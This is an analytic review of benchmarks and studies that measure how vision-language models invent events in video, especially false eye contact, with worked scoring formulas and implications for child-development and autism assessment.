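A model can answer a question about a video correctly and still invent something when it describes the same video. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that correctly confirmed that a clip showed one chameleon and then wrote a caption with two. How often a model seems to invent events therefore depends on the test format, and each common format can overstate or understate the problem.

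| Format | Can make invention look more common | Can make invention look rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | The question suggests the event, or there is no "unclear" option | The cases without the event are easy to reject |
| Multiple choice | There is no "none" option, so the model has to name an event | Only one option is true, so the model cannot report too many events |
| Same question about two videos | A missed event also fails the pair | The two videos differ in obvious ways |
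| Free description checked claim by claim | The reference text leaves out things that the video shows | The model avoids the subject, or the checker accepts vague claims |

### One set of questions in three formats

*Dr.V* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the same 1,000 questions in yes-or-no, multiple-choice and captioning form. The last two columns of the table correct the first two for guessing, using the formula (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). Chance is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 25% for multiple-choice questions with four options.

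| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Captioning | Yes or no, corrected | Multiple choice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 88% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 77% | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83% | 73% | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| InternVL2 | 79% | 69% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

The models score 9 or 10 points higher on yes-or-no questions than on multiple choice, but most of that gap comes from guessing. Their captioning scores are lower still, and probably understate the errors in free descriptions. The models had to write a caption using the right details from a list, such as a person, a red car and the verbs "drive", "show", "clean" and "close", which left little room to invent anything else.

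Tests that ask a model to choose between options can also hide its tendency to accept false statements. In *VidHal* (Choong, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024), each video comes with captions that contain different amounts of false content, and the model has to judge which caption is worse. A model could rank the captions correctly and still accept all of them when shown each one separately.

### Asking the same question about two videos

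*VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024), a benchmark published at CVPR in 2025, asks the same yes-or-no question about two videos, only one of which shows the action. The model has to say yes to one and no to the other. A model that always says yes scores zero, as does one that ignores the video and always gives the same answer to the same question, so the test has a built-in blind baseline.

If a model has recall r and false positive rate f, and its errors on the two videos are independent, then

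share of pairs correct = r(1 − f).

For eye contact in single frames, Qwen3-VL-8B has a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 41%. These rates give an accuracy of 76% on a balanced test, but only about 55% under the paired rule.

VidHalluc has 5,002 videos and 9,295 questions. To find pairs of videos that would confuse a model, Li and colleagues used two kinds of visual encoder. One kind was trained on captioned pictures, like the encoders in most VLMs, and the other on pictures alone. They kept pairs that the first kind represented as nearly identical and the second as clearly different. People then removed unsuitable pairs and corrected about 11% of the automatically written questions.

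The multiple-choice version offers four actions, including the one from the other video. These scores date from 2024.

| | Both yes-or-no answers correct | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 91% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 75% | 79% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 50% | 84% |
| PLLaVA | 35% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B | 27% | 78% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B usually picked the right action from a list, but it did little better than guessing when it had to accept an action in one video and reject it in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that models struggle to reject a similar action when they have no alternatives to compare it with. The paired score does not prove this, because a model also fails a pair when it misses the real action, but it does limit how often the model could have accepted an absent one. GPT-4o got 81% of the pairs right, so it answered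 yes to at most 19% of the questions about absent actions.

The models also left events out. When they had to put two actions in order, nearly half of their wrong answers mentioned only one of them.

The method for finding pairs would not work well for eye contact. If two clips show the same conversation but a man glances down at his plate in only one of them, both kinds of encoder represent the clips almost identically, so the filter would discard the pair. Researchers would have to choose such pairs by hand.

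Pairing two different questions about one video protects less well against guessing from text. Rawal and colleagues tested GPT-4o without the video on part of VideoHallucer, an older benchmark that uses such pairs. The model got 33% of the basic pairs right, compared with 25% for random guessing, and 61% in one category.

### Scoring a description sentence by sentence

ARGUS, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, tests free descriptions by comparing a model's description of each of 500 videos with a detailed human description. GPT-4o judges whether the human description supports each sentence by the model, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. It also classifies each sentence as a summary, a visual detail or an action, and finds the human sentence that supports it.

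An unsupported sentence costs 1 point, and each pair of actions in the wrong order costs 0.1. An algorithm then finds the cheapest way to match the two descriptions. If an action is out of order with more than ten others, it is cheaper to count it as invented. Otherwise the hallucination cost is

H = 100 × (U + 0.1 × I) / (n − d + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2),

where the model's description has n sentences, U of them unsupported and d of them supported actions, and I is the number of pairs in the wrong order. The denominator is the highest cost possible for that description. The omission cost swaps the two descriptions and asks which human sentences the model's text fails to support:

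O = 100 × (M + 0.1 × I) / (m − e + 0.1 × e(e − 1)/2),

where the human description has m sentences, of which M are missing from the model's text and e are actions that it does support.

Suppose a person describes a video clip in five sentences: "A girl and her mother sit at a table. The girl puts a block on a tower. The tower falls. The mother claps. The girl keeps her eyes on the blocks throughout." A model describes the same clip in the six sentences listed in the table.

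| Model's sentence | Human description | Video |
|---|---|---|
| A girl and her mother sit at a table. | Supports it | True |
| The girl puts a block on a tower. | Supports it | True |
| They look at each other. | Contradicts it | False |
| The mother claps. | Supports it | True, but too early |
| The tower falls. | Supports it | True |
| There is a lamp behind them. | Does not mention it | True |

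Two of the six sentences are unsupported, three describe supported actions, and one pair of actions is in the wrong order. The hallucination cost is (2 + 0.1) / (6 − 3 + 0.3), or 64%. The model left out one human-written sentence, about where the girl was looking, so the omission cost is (1 + 0.1) / (5 − 3 + 0.3), or 48%.

Only one of the model's six sentences is false. The cost is much higher than one in six partly because the lamp counts as invented, although it is in the video. The formula also removes supported actions from the denominator, apart from the small allowance for order. With up to 20 supported actions, this makes the cost higher than the share of unsupported sentences. The model reported four events and three of them happened, so its precision on events alone is 75%. The result also depends on how finely the checker divides the text. "They look at each other" is one false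 claim, but it can also be split into two one-way looks, and one of these, the mother looking at the girl, may well have happened.

Rawal and colleagues tested 23 models, usually with 16 frames per video. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%, and an omission cost of about 60%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, an open model, had a slightly higher hallucination cost of 45%, but its omission cost was 85%. Most of the models had higher omission costs than hallucination costs, which fits the results from NEST, where models missed more reactions than they invented.

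The amount of detail in the human descriptions affects this comparison. They average 477 words for videos that average 26 seconds, so a model can easily leave something out. If the descriptions were shorter, the same model would omit less and seem to invent more, because they would support fewer of its true sentences. Models that invented more also tended to omit more, with a correlation of 0.65, so differences in caution alone do not explain the differences between models. Using more frames reduced omissions in all five models tested for this, but consistently reduced invention in only three.

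The scores were otherwise fairly stable. Rewording the request for a description changed the hallucination cost by only a few points, and people agreed with about 91% of the judge's decisions. Most disagreements were about fine visual details, which could matter for gaze.

### Separating invented cues from misinterpreted ones

Comparing a model's output with a written reference does not show why the model was wrong. For *VIBE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser, 2025), people watched short clips from television shows and checked the visual cues that a model had reported, such as a smile or a furrowed brow. They decided whether each cue was in the video and, if it was, whether the model had interpreted it correctly. In one clip, a man smiles with tears in his eyes while a woman comforts him. The model detected the smile but interpreted it as joy.

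The raters agreed on more than 1,200 cues. They judged 27.3% of them to be absent from the video, and 27.5% of the rest to be misinterpreted. So out of every 100 cues, about 27 were invented, 20 were real but misinterpreted, and 53 were real and correctly interpreted.

Chakraborty and colleagues grouped similar cues, examined the errors in each group, and concluded that misinterpretation is the most common failure in emotion recognition, especially for gaze and brows. The evidence for this ranking is mixed, because invented cues outnumber misinterpreted ones in the total counts. The errors varied with the type of cue. The model often invented smiles and also misinterpreted real ones, while it seldom invented the way a person was leaning but often misinterpreted it.

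If a video showed a girl's head turned towards her father and a model reported that she was looking at him, the raters would mark the look as invented rather than "misinterpreted", because the look itself was not in the video. Their method therefore does not distinguish between eye contact that a model inferred from head direction and eye contact that it reported from expectation alone.

The percentages are also not typical error rates, because all the cues came from one model, InternVL2-26B, and from clips in which attempts to identify the speaker's emotion had failed. For joy, Chakraborty and colleagues report that missed cues outnumber invented ones, but the raters checked only cues the model had mentioned, so they could not count the ones it missed. The raters agreed 74.5% of the time on whether a cue was present (guessing would give 50%) and 52.8% of the time on whether the interpretation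 was correct (guessing would give 33%).

VIBE also includes 994 questions with two possible interpretations of a real cue. People answered 92.5% of a sample correctly, and GPT-4o mini answered 75.3% of the full set correctly. One of the two options was the original model's interpretation, and GPT-4o mini was strongly biased toward it. It chose that option at least 90% of the time when the option was right and 69 to 83% of the time when it was wrong, depending on how the researchers had written the alternative.

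### Testing the tools that look for errors

Checking long descriptions by hand takes time, so researchers have built detectors that check text against video automatically. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, published a test of such tools in September. The test, called VidHalLoc, has 2,000 pairs of true and false statements about 1,090 videos, divided equally among eight categories:

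- whether a thing or scene is present
- what kind of thing it is
- how many there are
- what properties it has
- where it is relative to something else
- what action takes place
- the order of two events
- how the camera moves or the shot changes

A group of AI agents wrote the statements. One agent extracted a fact from the video and another checked it. A third agent, which could not see the video, changed one detail, such as people "riding" horses through shallow water to "leading" them. A fourth checked that nothing else had changed, and a fifth compared both statements with the video. People reviewed 800 of these pairs of statements and found that the assigned category was right for 98.75%.

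Chen and colleagues tested 15 systems on 800 pairs. Each system judged the two statements separately and had to accept the true one and reject the false one. The table shows some general VLMs, followed by the four dedicated detectors. The last column is the positive prediction rate, calculated from the second and third columns.

| System | Accepts true statements | Accepts false statements | Both correct | Accepts, overall |
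|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98% | 15% | 84% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96% | 16% | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 7% | 80% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88% | 17% | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98% | 52% | 47% | 75% |
| FIFA | 44% | 11% | 35% | 28% |
| Owl-Con | 68% | 41% | 33% | 54% |
| PAC-S | 48% | 43% | 7% | 45% |
| EMScore | 67% | 63% | 7% | 65% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

These results also give more recent evidence on the skill that VidHalluc tests, although the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The best models now reject most false statements, even when only one detail is wrong. The instructions help by telling the models to reject a statement if the evidence is insufficient. GPT-5 rejects more statements than it accepts, while Gemini-3-Flash accepts more than it rejects. Qwen3-VL-8B accepts 17% of the false statements, far below its 41% false positive rate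 for eye contact in single frames, so a model's general error rate is a poor guide to its performance on eye contact.

The dedicated detectors do much worse. PAC-S and EMScore measure how similar a text is to the video, so a false statement that differs from the true one in one detail gets almost the same score. As a result, the detectors usually accept both statements or reject both. EMScore did better at comparing statements than at judging them one by one, giving the true statement the higher score in 62% of pairs.

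FIFA, the best of the four, breaks a text into simple facts and checks each one. It catches most false statements but also rejects more than half of the true ones. At these rates, if a description made ten claims and one was false, FIFA would flag about five true claims along with the false one. A researcher who trusted it would greatly overestimate how much the model invents. Gemini-3-Flash would flag a true claim in about one such description in six and miss the false claim about as often.

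All these figures may be too optimistic for social events. On average, the 15 systems got both answers right in 55% of pairs about things and their properties, but in only 35% of pairs about actions, order and camera movement. Even Gemini-3-Flash got only 56% of the pairs right for descriptions of actions. VidHalLoc also has no category for gaze and leaves out errors about who performed an action.

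### Checking claims against places and times

A detector is easier to trust if it shows where it found its evidence. The 10,000 questions in Dr.V come with annotations that show where the relevant objects are in the picture and when they appear. A separate system, Dr.V-Agent, uses this kind of evidence to check a model's answers:

1. GPT-4o lists the objects, events and causes that the question and answer mention.
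2. Two object detectors look for each object, and the system keeps the area on which they agree.
3. If the claim involves an event, two other tools look for the time at which it happens.
4. If the claim involves a cause, two VLMs describe that part of the video.
5. A language model compares the evidence with the answer, and the original model gets a chance to revise it.

This raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 77% to 88%. The gain was larger for objects (81% to 95%) than for actions (73% to 78%).

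The tools locate things only roughly. On a sample of 2,000 cases, the two event detectors had average overlaps of 54% and 56% with the correct time span. The object detectors overlapped the correct place and time by more than half in fewer than 40% of cases. An error of a second matters little when a man is washing a car, but it can make a tool miss a glance altogether. Finding two people in the same place at the same time also does not show that they looked at each other.

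### A protocol for eye contact

None of these benchmarks directly measures how often a model invents eye contact in ordinary video. To measure this, researchers could start with a random sample of clips from the kind of footage people will give the model. Random sampling keeps eye contact about as common as it is in that footage, which matters because precision falls when an event is rare. With 1,000 clips, 100 of which show eye contact, a false positive rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about two points, and a recall of 80% would have a margin of about eight points. Clips from the same recording are not independent, so researchers should calculate the margins by resampling whole recordings, as Chen and colleagues did with their videos.

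At least two people should label each clip at full speed, with the option to mark it as unclear. Raw agreement is misleading when eye contact is rare. If two annotators each say yes to a random 10% of clips, they agree on 82% of clips by chance. An agreement of 90% is then only 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Comparing each annotator with the others would show how often one person reports eye contact that the others do not see.

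A second set of clips should contain near misses, in which there is no eye contact but a model might easily report it. Each kind of near miss tests a different explanation for why models report eye contact that didn't happen.

| Near miss | What a high false positive rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| Two heads face each other, but one person looks down at a plate | The model relies on head direction |
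| A man looks at a woman, who looks out of the window | The model treats a one-way look as mutual |
| Two people look at the same toy | The model confuses shared attention with eye contact |
| Two people talk side by side without looking at each other | The model expects eye contact in conversation |
| A woman looks at one twin while the other twin looks at her | The model mixes people up |

Where possible, each near miss should come with a clip of the same people making eye contact, so that researchers can also use the paired rule. Researchers should keep the near-miss results separate from those for the random sample, because near misses are deliberately harder than ordinary clips.

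The model should answer the same question about every clip, once with "unclear" as an option and once without it. It should also answer without the video, which gives the blind baseline. The most direct check for overestimation compares how often the model reports eye contact with the share of clips that show it. Equal rates would not prove the model accurate, since it could miss 50 real cases and report 50 that did not happen. The study should therefore publish the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

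Finally, the model should describe each clip in its own words, with a prompt that does not mention gaze. Because the study looks for one event chosen in advance, researchers can still calculate a false positive rate, which is the share of clips without eye contact whose descriptions report it. They would need to decide beforehand whether phrases such as "they share a smile" count as reports of eye contact. If a model classifies the descriptions, people should check a sample of its decisions, including some where it found no mention of eye contact.

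## Errors in child development, clinical and robot settings

Clinicians often judge a child's development from recordings of ordinary play. They note by hand where the child looks, what the child does and how the parent responds, which takes a long time. VLMs could do some of this work, but eye contact is one of the things clinicians look for, so a false report of it could affect the assessment.

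### Joint attention between parents and children

Shi, Le and Choo (2025), in *Towards Multimodal Large-Language Models for Parent-Child Interaction*, tested three VLMs on 26 YouTube videos of one adult and one child. Two speech-language pathologists had marked where the child's joint attention was strong or poor. They considered it strong when the child kept consistent eye contact and engaged actively with the parent. Each model had to find stretches of strong or poor joint attention, give their start and end times, and describe and label them. The researchers then compared the descriptions with the videos.

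| Model | Descriptions that were accurate | Descriptions that mentioned eye contact | Eye-contact mentions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 24% | 63% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 51% | 92% | 44% |
| Video-ChatGPT | 36% | 0% | – |

The study defines the last measure as a share of all accurate descriptions, but GPT-4o would then be correct about eye contact more often than it mentioned it. This is impossible, so the table lists the figure as a share of the mentions.

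On that reading, Gemini mentioned eye contact in about 92 of every 100 descriptions and was wrong in about 52. Shi and colleagues say that it often assumed the child and parent were making eye contact. GPT-4o mentioned eye contact in 24 of every 100 descriptions and was wrong in about nine. It made far fewer of these errors, mainly because it mentioned eye contact less often. It probably missed some real eye contact too, but the researchers did not count how often eye contact occurred, so its recall is unknown. Video-ChatGPT never mentioned eye contact.

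The prompt may have contributed to Gemini's errors. It defined joint attention as the child making eye contact and being fully engaged with the parent, and its sample description had a child looking at his mother. A model that applied this definition literally would report eye contact in every stretch it picked. GPT-4o had the same instructions and mostly did not do this, but its input was different. Gemini processed the whole video with sound, while GPT-4o got still frames and a transcript with notes the researchers had added, such as "the child is laughing".

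GPT-4o and Gemini were also very poor at finding the right moments. Each found only about one of the 62 stretches that the two pathologists agreed on, 58 of which were strong. A model's answer counted as a match if its overlap with one of these stretches was at least 30% of the total time the two covered.

The test was harsh. The agreed strong stretches lasted 3.65 seconds on average, so an answer longer than about 12 seconds would fail even if it contained the whole stretch. The pathologists might have struggled to match each other, because one marked strong stretches averaging 5.2 seconds and the other 14.9 seconds. Even if the shorter stretch lay entirely within the longer one, the overlap would be only 35%.

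Shi and colleagues attribute the models' poor results to a weak grasp of eye contact that the child initiates. The descriptions support this for Gemini. They do not show that eye contact was why the models could not find the stretches, because GPT-4o described scenes accurately and was only slightly better at timing. Its answers overlapped the experts' stretches by 2.3% on average, compared with 1.8% for Gemini. Giving the models a correct record of the child's looks would test the explanation, since their timing should improve if eye contact is the main obstacle.

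### Working from the experts' own method

For the follow-up on 25 videos, Shi and Choo interviewed three pathologists and built their methods into the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro first described each person's gaze, actions and sounds. A separate step then rated the child's joint attention as strong, moderate or poor, using only those descriptions and a few examples from the experts. The ratings matched the experts' labels just over 64% of the time on average.

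*Human–AI Alignment of Multimodal Large Language Models with Speech-Language Pathologists* (Shi and Choo, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports an average precision of over 75% on 26 videos. Because that is an average precision, the difference between it and the 64% does not show that performance fell. The 64% is also hard to interpret on its own, partly because the experts often disagreed. Every stretch that an expert left unmarked counted as moderate, so a program that always answered "moderate" might also score well.

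The earlier version attributes the failure of the original test to the models' limited sensitivity to eye contact. Limited sensitivity can mean reporting eye contact too often as well as missing it. If a model mentions eye contact in 92% of its descriptions, its answer hardly depends on what the child does.

One step describes the video, and a second judges joint attention from that description without receiving the video. This split makes errors easier to find, because a pathologist can check a sentence about the child's gaze against five seconds of video. Without that check, if the first step wrongly describes the child as looking at the parent instead of a toy, the second cannot correct it. Most of the videos were demonstrations by professionals, with a steady camera and a clear view of both people, so ordinary home recordings are likely to be harder.

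Shi and Choo (2026), in *More Than 1v1*, applied the same method to five families who had children under three and filmed themselves at home. Three pathologists reviewed the model's analyses and found the format familiar, but distinguished the analyses from clinical judgement because the model had no information about the child's history. They also worried that a label such as "Poor" could hurt parents, so the version for parents replaced the labels with supportive summaries and suggestions.

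This study did not measure how often the model was wrong, but it raises two concerns that apply to invented eye contact. Parents may trust an analysis too much because it includes timelines and a systematic breakdown, and gentle wording may obscure a real problem. A parent who reads that her son often looked at her could be reassured by eye contact that never happened. Parents were in the room, though, so they can compare the summary with what they remember.

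### Scoring behaviour for autism assessment

More training can bring a model's scores closer to clinicians'. In *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026) collected 595 home videos of children from a mobile game that parents and children play together, from YouTube and from two hospitals in Bangladesh. The videos were typically about 90 seconds long, and clinicians rated 30 behaviours in each, mostly on a scale from 0 to 3.

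The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on 400 of the videos and used another 96 to choose the best version. They tested it on 99 other children, 49 with autism and 50 without. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
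|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with clinicians (kappa) | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Children with autism identified | 16 of 49 | 31 of 49 |
| Children without autism wrongly flagged | 6 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Accuracy of the model's diagnosis | 61% | 72% |

Agreement improved for 27 of the 28 behaviours that the researchers could compare. Joint attention had one of the largest gains, at 0.23. The diagnoses improved even though the training data contained only the ratings of behaviour.

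The clinicians' scoring of the same videos gave the right diagnosis 70% of the time, so much of the remaining error probably comes from how little a short clip shows. A separate classifier that used the model's 30 ratings gave the best results, with 77% of diagnoses correct. It did about equally well with the clinicians' ratings, but with only 99 children, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

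The fine-tuned model's agreement score averages 0.56, below the 0.60 that Honarmand and colleagues cite as the usual threshold for substantial agreement, so the title's description of the scoring as "clinician-grade" is generous. The model also missed 18 of the 49 children with autism. In the general population, most of the children it flagged would not have autism. About one in 31 children in the United States has autism, so a group of 3,100 would include about 100 with autism. At the rates in the test, the model would flag 63 of them and 600 of the other 3,000.

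The 30 behaviours include social gaze, but the study does not name it among the seven with the largest gains or the three with the highest agreement. A kappa for eye contact would not show whether the model reported too much or too little of it, because both errors lower kappa. The researchers could settle this by publishing the model's average eye-contact rating beside the clinicians' average, separately for children with and without autism.

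### How invented eye contact can hide a sign

Reduced eye contact is one of the signs clinicians look for when assessing a child for autism. Because this sign is the absence of a behavior, a model hides it by reporting eye contact that did not happen, rather than by missing something the child did, as it would with a sign such as repeated hand movements.

The table applies Qwen3-VL-8B's 93% recall and 41% false positive rate for eye contact in single video frames to children who make eye contact more or less often. It illustrates the effect and does not predict how the model would perform on recordings of children.

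| Real share of moments with eye contact | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 0% | 41% |

If a child makes eye contact in 10% of moments, the model reports it in 46%. The reported difference between this child and one who makes eye contact in 50% of moments is 21 points instead of 40. A clinic that used the model's reports to flag every child below 30%, a sensible threshold for human coding, would flag no one.

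The clinic could choose a new threshold to suit the model, but this works well only if the model makes errors at the same rate for every child. If it infers gaze from head direction, it will falsely report eye contact more often for a child who faces his father but looks past him than for one who turns away. The first child might then appear to make the most eye contact.

Before fine-tuning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagnoses erred towards typical development. It missed 33 children with autism and wrongly flagged only six without it. Honarmand and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning replaced the model's general expectations about typical children with the clinicians' way of scoring. The missed cases could reflect invented eye contact or overlooked repetitive movements, but we cannot tell which from the diagnoses alone.

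When a model misses eye contact that did happen, it makes the child's behaviour look less typical than it is, and the family could go through an assessment the child does not need.

### Leaving gaze to eye trackers

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring gaze with eye trackers instead of asking the VLM about it. Baig, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GazeBehavior Annotation Toolkit (GBAT)*, did this with recordings of 41 pairs of caregivers and children aged three to four. Each person wore an eye tracker with a forward-facing camera. A researcher marks each object with a few points, and a segmentation model follows its outline through the video. The software records the object under the gaze point as the target. The VLM, Tarsier2-7B, labels only posture and hand actions, using footage from cameras in the room.

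Even on these simpler questions, the VLM's reliability depended on how much the video showed. Baig and colleagues compared its labels with those of one human annotator on segments from nine pairs. Agreement was highest for the caregiver's posture, followed by the child's posture, the caregiver's hands and the child's hands. The children usually sat with their backs to the cameras, which often hid their hands.

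In one segment, a caregiver's hand followed a toy that the child was moving under the table. The table hid that hand, and the VLM based its answer on the other hand, which was resting on the caregiver's leg. The annotator could also watch the eye-tracker recordings, so part of the disagreement comes from the annotator's extra information rather than better judgement.

Eye trackers can't be used on existing home videos, because both people have to wear them during the recording. Eye tracking also took about 16 hours of computing to follow 59 kinds of object through a 20-minute recording, compared with about half an hour for the VLM's labels.

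### Right actions from wrong descriptions

A robot that approaches people also has to interpret their gaze, but can sometimes act correctly on a wrong description. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a researcher secretly steered a wheeled rubbish bin around a university café for five days. The bin approached people, who could throw something away, wave it off or ignore it.

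The researchers later replayed 30 of these encounters to an automatic system. A small program looked for moments when someone's head turned quickly or the robot came within 1.2 metres of them. It sent a short clip of each moment to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a coloured box around the person. The VLM described the person's behaviour five times, and further prompts combined the descriptions and chose one of three actions for the robot: approach, leave or "probe", which meant continuing as before to see how the person reacted.

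An expert judged the results for 108 clips in which the program had detected a shift of gaze. The researchers tried two ways of combining the five descriptions. Majority voting meant keeping behaviours that at least four of the five mentioned. Self-critique meant looking for contradictions between the descriptions and checking them against the video.

| | Majority voting | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|
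| Description right | 65 of 108 | 65 of 108 |
| Action right | 80 of 108 | 79 of 108 |
| Probed because it was uncertain | 22 | 11 |
| Those probes that were right | 10 | 5 |
| Invented behaviours in the final descriptions | 1 | 5 |

A wrong description can lead to the right action because many descriptions call for the same action. If a woman glances at the robot and goes back to her laptop, the model may miss the glance and report that she kept working throughout, but the robot should leave her alone either way. Bu and colleagues found that the five descriptions could differ on a detail such as a brief glance and still agree completely on what the person wanted. The option to probe also makes a correct action more likely, because it counts as correct whenever the person's behaviour is ambiguous.

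These totals are weaker evidence of robustness than they may seem. Even if all 65 correct descriptions led to the right action, at least 14 or 15 of the 43 wrong ones must have too. That is about a third, the rate expected from choosing at random among three actions. The true number could be higher, but finding it would require counting the right actions among the wrong descriptions. The expert had also helped label the original recordings, and read the model's account while judging it, which may have made plausible accounts easier to accept.

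Most of the wrong descriptions seem to contain omissions or misreadings rather than inventions. If the counts of invented behaviours cover the same clips, inventions explain at most five of the 43 errors under self-critique and at most one under majority voting. Majority voting removes any behaviour that only one of the five descriptions mentions, whether it is an invention or a real glance missing from the other four. Self-critique kept more of both, and the two methods were equally accurate.

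The robot also gets further chances to read a signal, because people in the café repeated theirs when it did not respond. For example, they gave it a second dismissive look if it kept coming. Replaying the recordings could not show whether this repetition would correct the system's mistakes, since the people in them were reacting to the researcher's steering.

A clinician who uses a recording to count how often a child made eye contact needs the description itself to be right, because the recording offers no second chance to correct a mistake. For the same reason, the fact that a robot usually acts correctly does not mean its log of who looked at whom is reliable.

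### Close agreement with human ratings

The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which a model rated 138 social features in 234 clips, most of them from Hollywood films. The features ranged from crying and touching someone to personality traits. Despite the title, the main results come from the newer GPT-4.1, which received eight frames per clip and a transcript of the speech. The researchers averaged its ratings over five runs. Ten people rated each feature in each clip.

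The analysis covered 136 features, because people saw no trace of the other two. Across all 136, the model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the human averages. The next table gives the average of the correlations calculated separately for each feature.

| Ratings compared | Average correlation for the video clips |
|---|---|
| One person and the average of the others | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 and the average of ten people | 0.74 |
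| Two groups of five people | 0.81 |

For 85% of the features, GPT-4.1 predicted the average human rating better than a single person's ratings did. In an earlier version of the study (Santavirta, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo did so for 22%. GPT-4.1's ratings cost about $100, while the human ratings cost more than $10,000.

Santavirta and colleagues do not discuss eye contact separately, but the closest feature they single out, "ignoring someone", had the lowest correlation of all, at 0.27. To recognise that one person is ignoring another, a viewer has to notice the lack of a response. A model has to do the same to detect that a child does not look back. However, ignoring someone involves more than gaze, and eight frames may be too few to show it.

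Even a high correlation for eye contact would not rule out a constant overestimate, because correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, regardless of their level. If a model always rated eye contact three points higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 10, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with theirs.

| Clip | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
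| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 7 |
| E | 6 | 9 |

With x for people's ratings, y for the model's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Adding three points to every rating also adds three to the model's average, so each difference y − ȳ still equals x − x̄. The correlation is therefore 1, even though the model reports some eye contact in clip A, where people saw none.

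Weighted kappa does react to such a shift. In the quadratic form that Honarmand and colleagues used to select their model, it equals

κ = 2 cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²],

where var is the variance and cov the covariance. For the five clips this gives 0.51 instead of 1. It also means that the improvement in the autism study could have come partly from removing a constant shift in the ratings and partly from tracking the children's behaviour better.

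The film study also used brain scans of 97 people who watched similar clips. The researchers predicted which brain areas respond to each feature, once from the model's ratings and once from the human ones, and the overall maps were nearly identical. This result has the same limitation, because such an analysis depends on how the ratings change from clip to clip and hardly at all on how high they are.

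Overall, GPT-4.1 did not overestimate. Its ratings were generally lower than people's when people rated a feature below 5 out of 10, and showed no such bias at higher ratings. Santavirta and colleagues suggest that people may be better at noticing slight signs of a feature. Part of the gap may also arise because ratings can't go below zero, so when a feature is absent, a single person who thinks they see it raises the human average. The model's lower ratings are a general tendency across 136 features, so it could still overestimate one of them. Both sets of ratings are public, so anyone can check a feature by subtracting the human average from the model's.

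## Changing prompts, decoding and training

The easiest way to reduce false reports of eye contact is to change the prompt. Changing how the model chooses its words takes more computing, and training also needs labelled examples. Any of these can lower the false positive rate just by making the model answer "no" more often. For example, changing a random half of Qwen3-VL-8B's "yes" answers about single video frames to "no" would lower its false positive rate from 41% to about 20%, but it would also lower recall from 93% to 46%, and 69% of the remaining "yes" answers would be right, the same as before. A remedy improves the model's judgement only if it removes a larger share of the false reports than of the correct ones.

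### Asking the model to reason first

Wang and colleagues compared four prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first asks for the answer directly, and the second asks the model to analyse the picture step by step. The third lists the steps, such as describing the scene, identifying the activity and working out gaze direction from the head and eyes. The fourth adds two worked examples. The table shows the error in gaze direction on photographs and the F1 scores on single frames of VideoAttentionTarget.

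| Prompt | Error in gaze direction | F1, eye contact | F1, looking at a person | F1, shared attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48.5° | 0.794 | 0.699 | 0.630 |
| Step by step | 36.2° | 0.749 | 0.691 | 0.608 |
| Listed steps | 33.5° | 0.768 | 0.695 | 0.633 |
| Worked examples | 30.7° | 0.756 | 0.643 | 0.538 |

Reasoning made the model better at locating what a person was looking at but worse at recognising eye contact. The scores don't show whether it falsely reported eye contact more often or missed it more often. On a balanced test, an F1 of 0.749 could mean a false positive rate of zero with a recall of 60%, a false positive rate of 67% with perfect recall, or anything in between.

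The model may have invented more because each word it writes affects the next. If it starts with "a mother and her daughter are chatting", it becomes more likely to mention eye contact next, even though that opening, which may be true, adds no information about anyone's eyes. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) describes this problem in video models, whose reasoning can be logically sound but start from details that the video does not show. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that as a reasoning model's reasoning grew longer, its attention to the image fell and its attention to the instructions rose. Reasoning also lowered most models' accuracy on UCF101-AD's clips of familiar settings without the usual action.

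The model may instead have missed more real eye contact. Qwen3-VL-8B seems to judge eye contact from a single impression of the scene, which works fairly well. When it reasons, it estimates each person's gaze separately, and is still off by 30 degrees or more on average. Errors that large would often make it miss people who are looking at each other. Publishing how often the model answered yes under each prompt would show which explanation is right.

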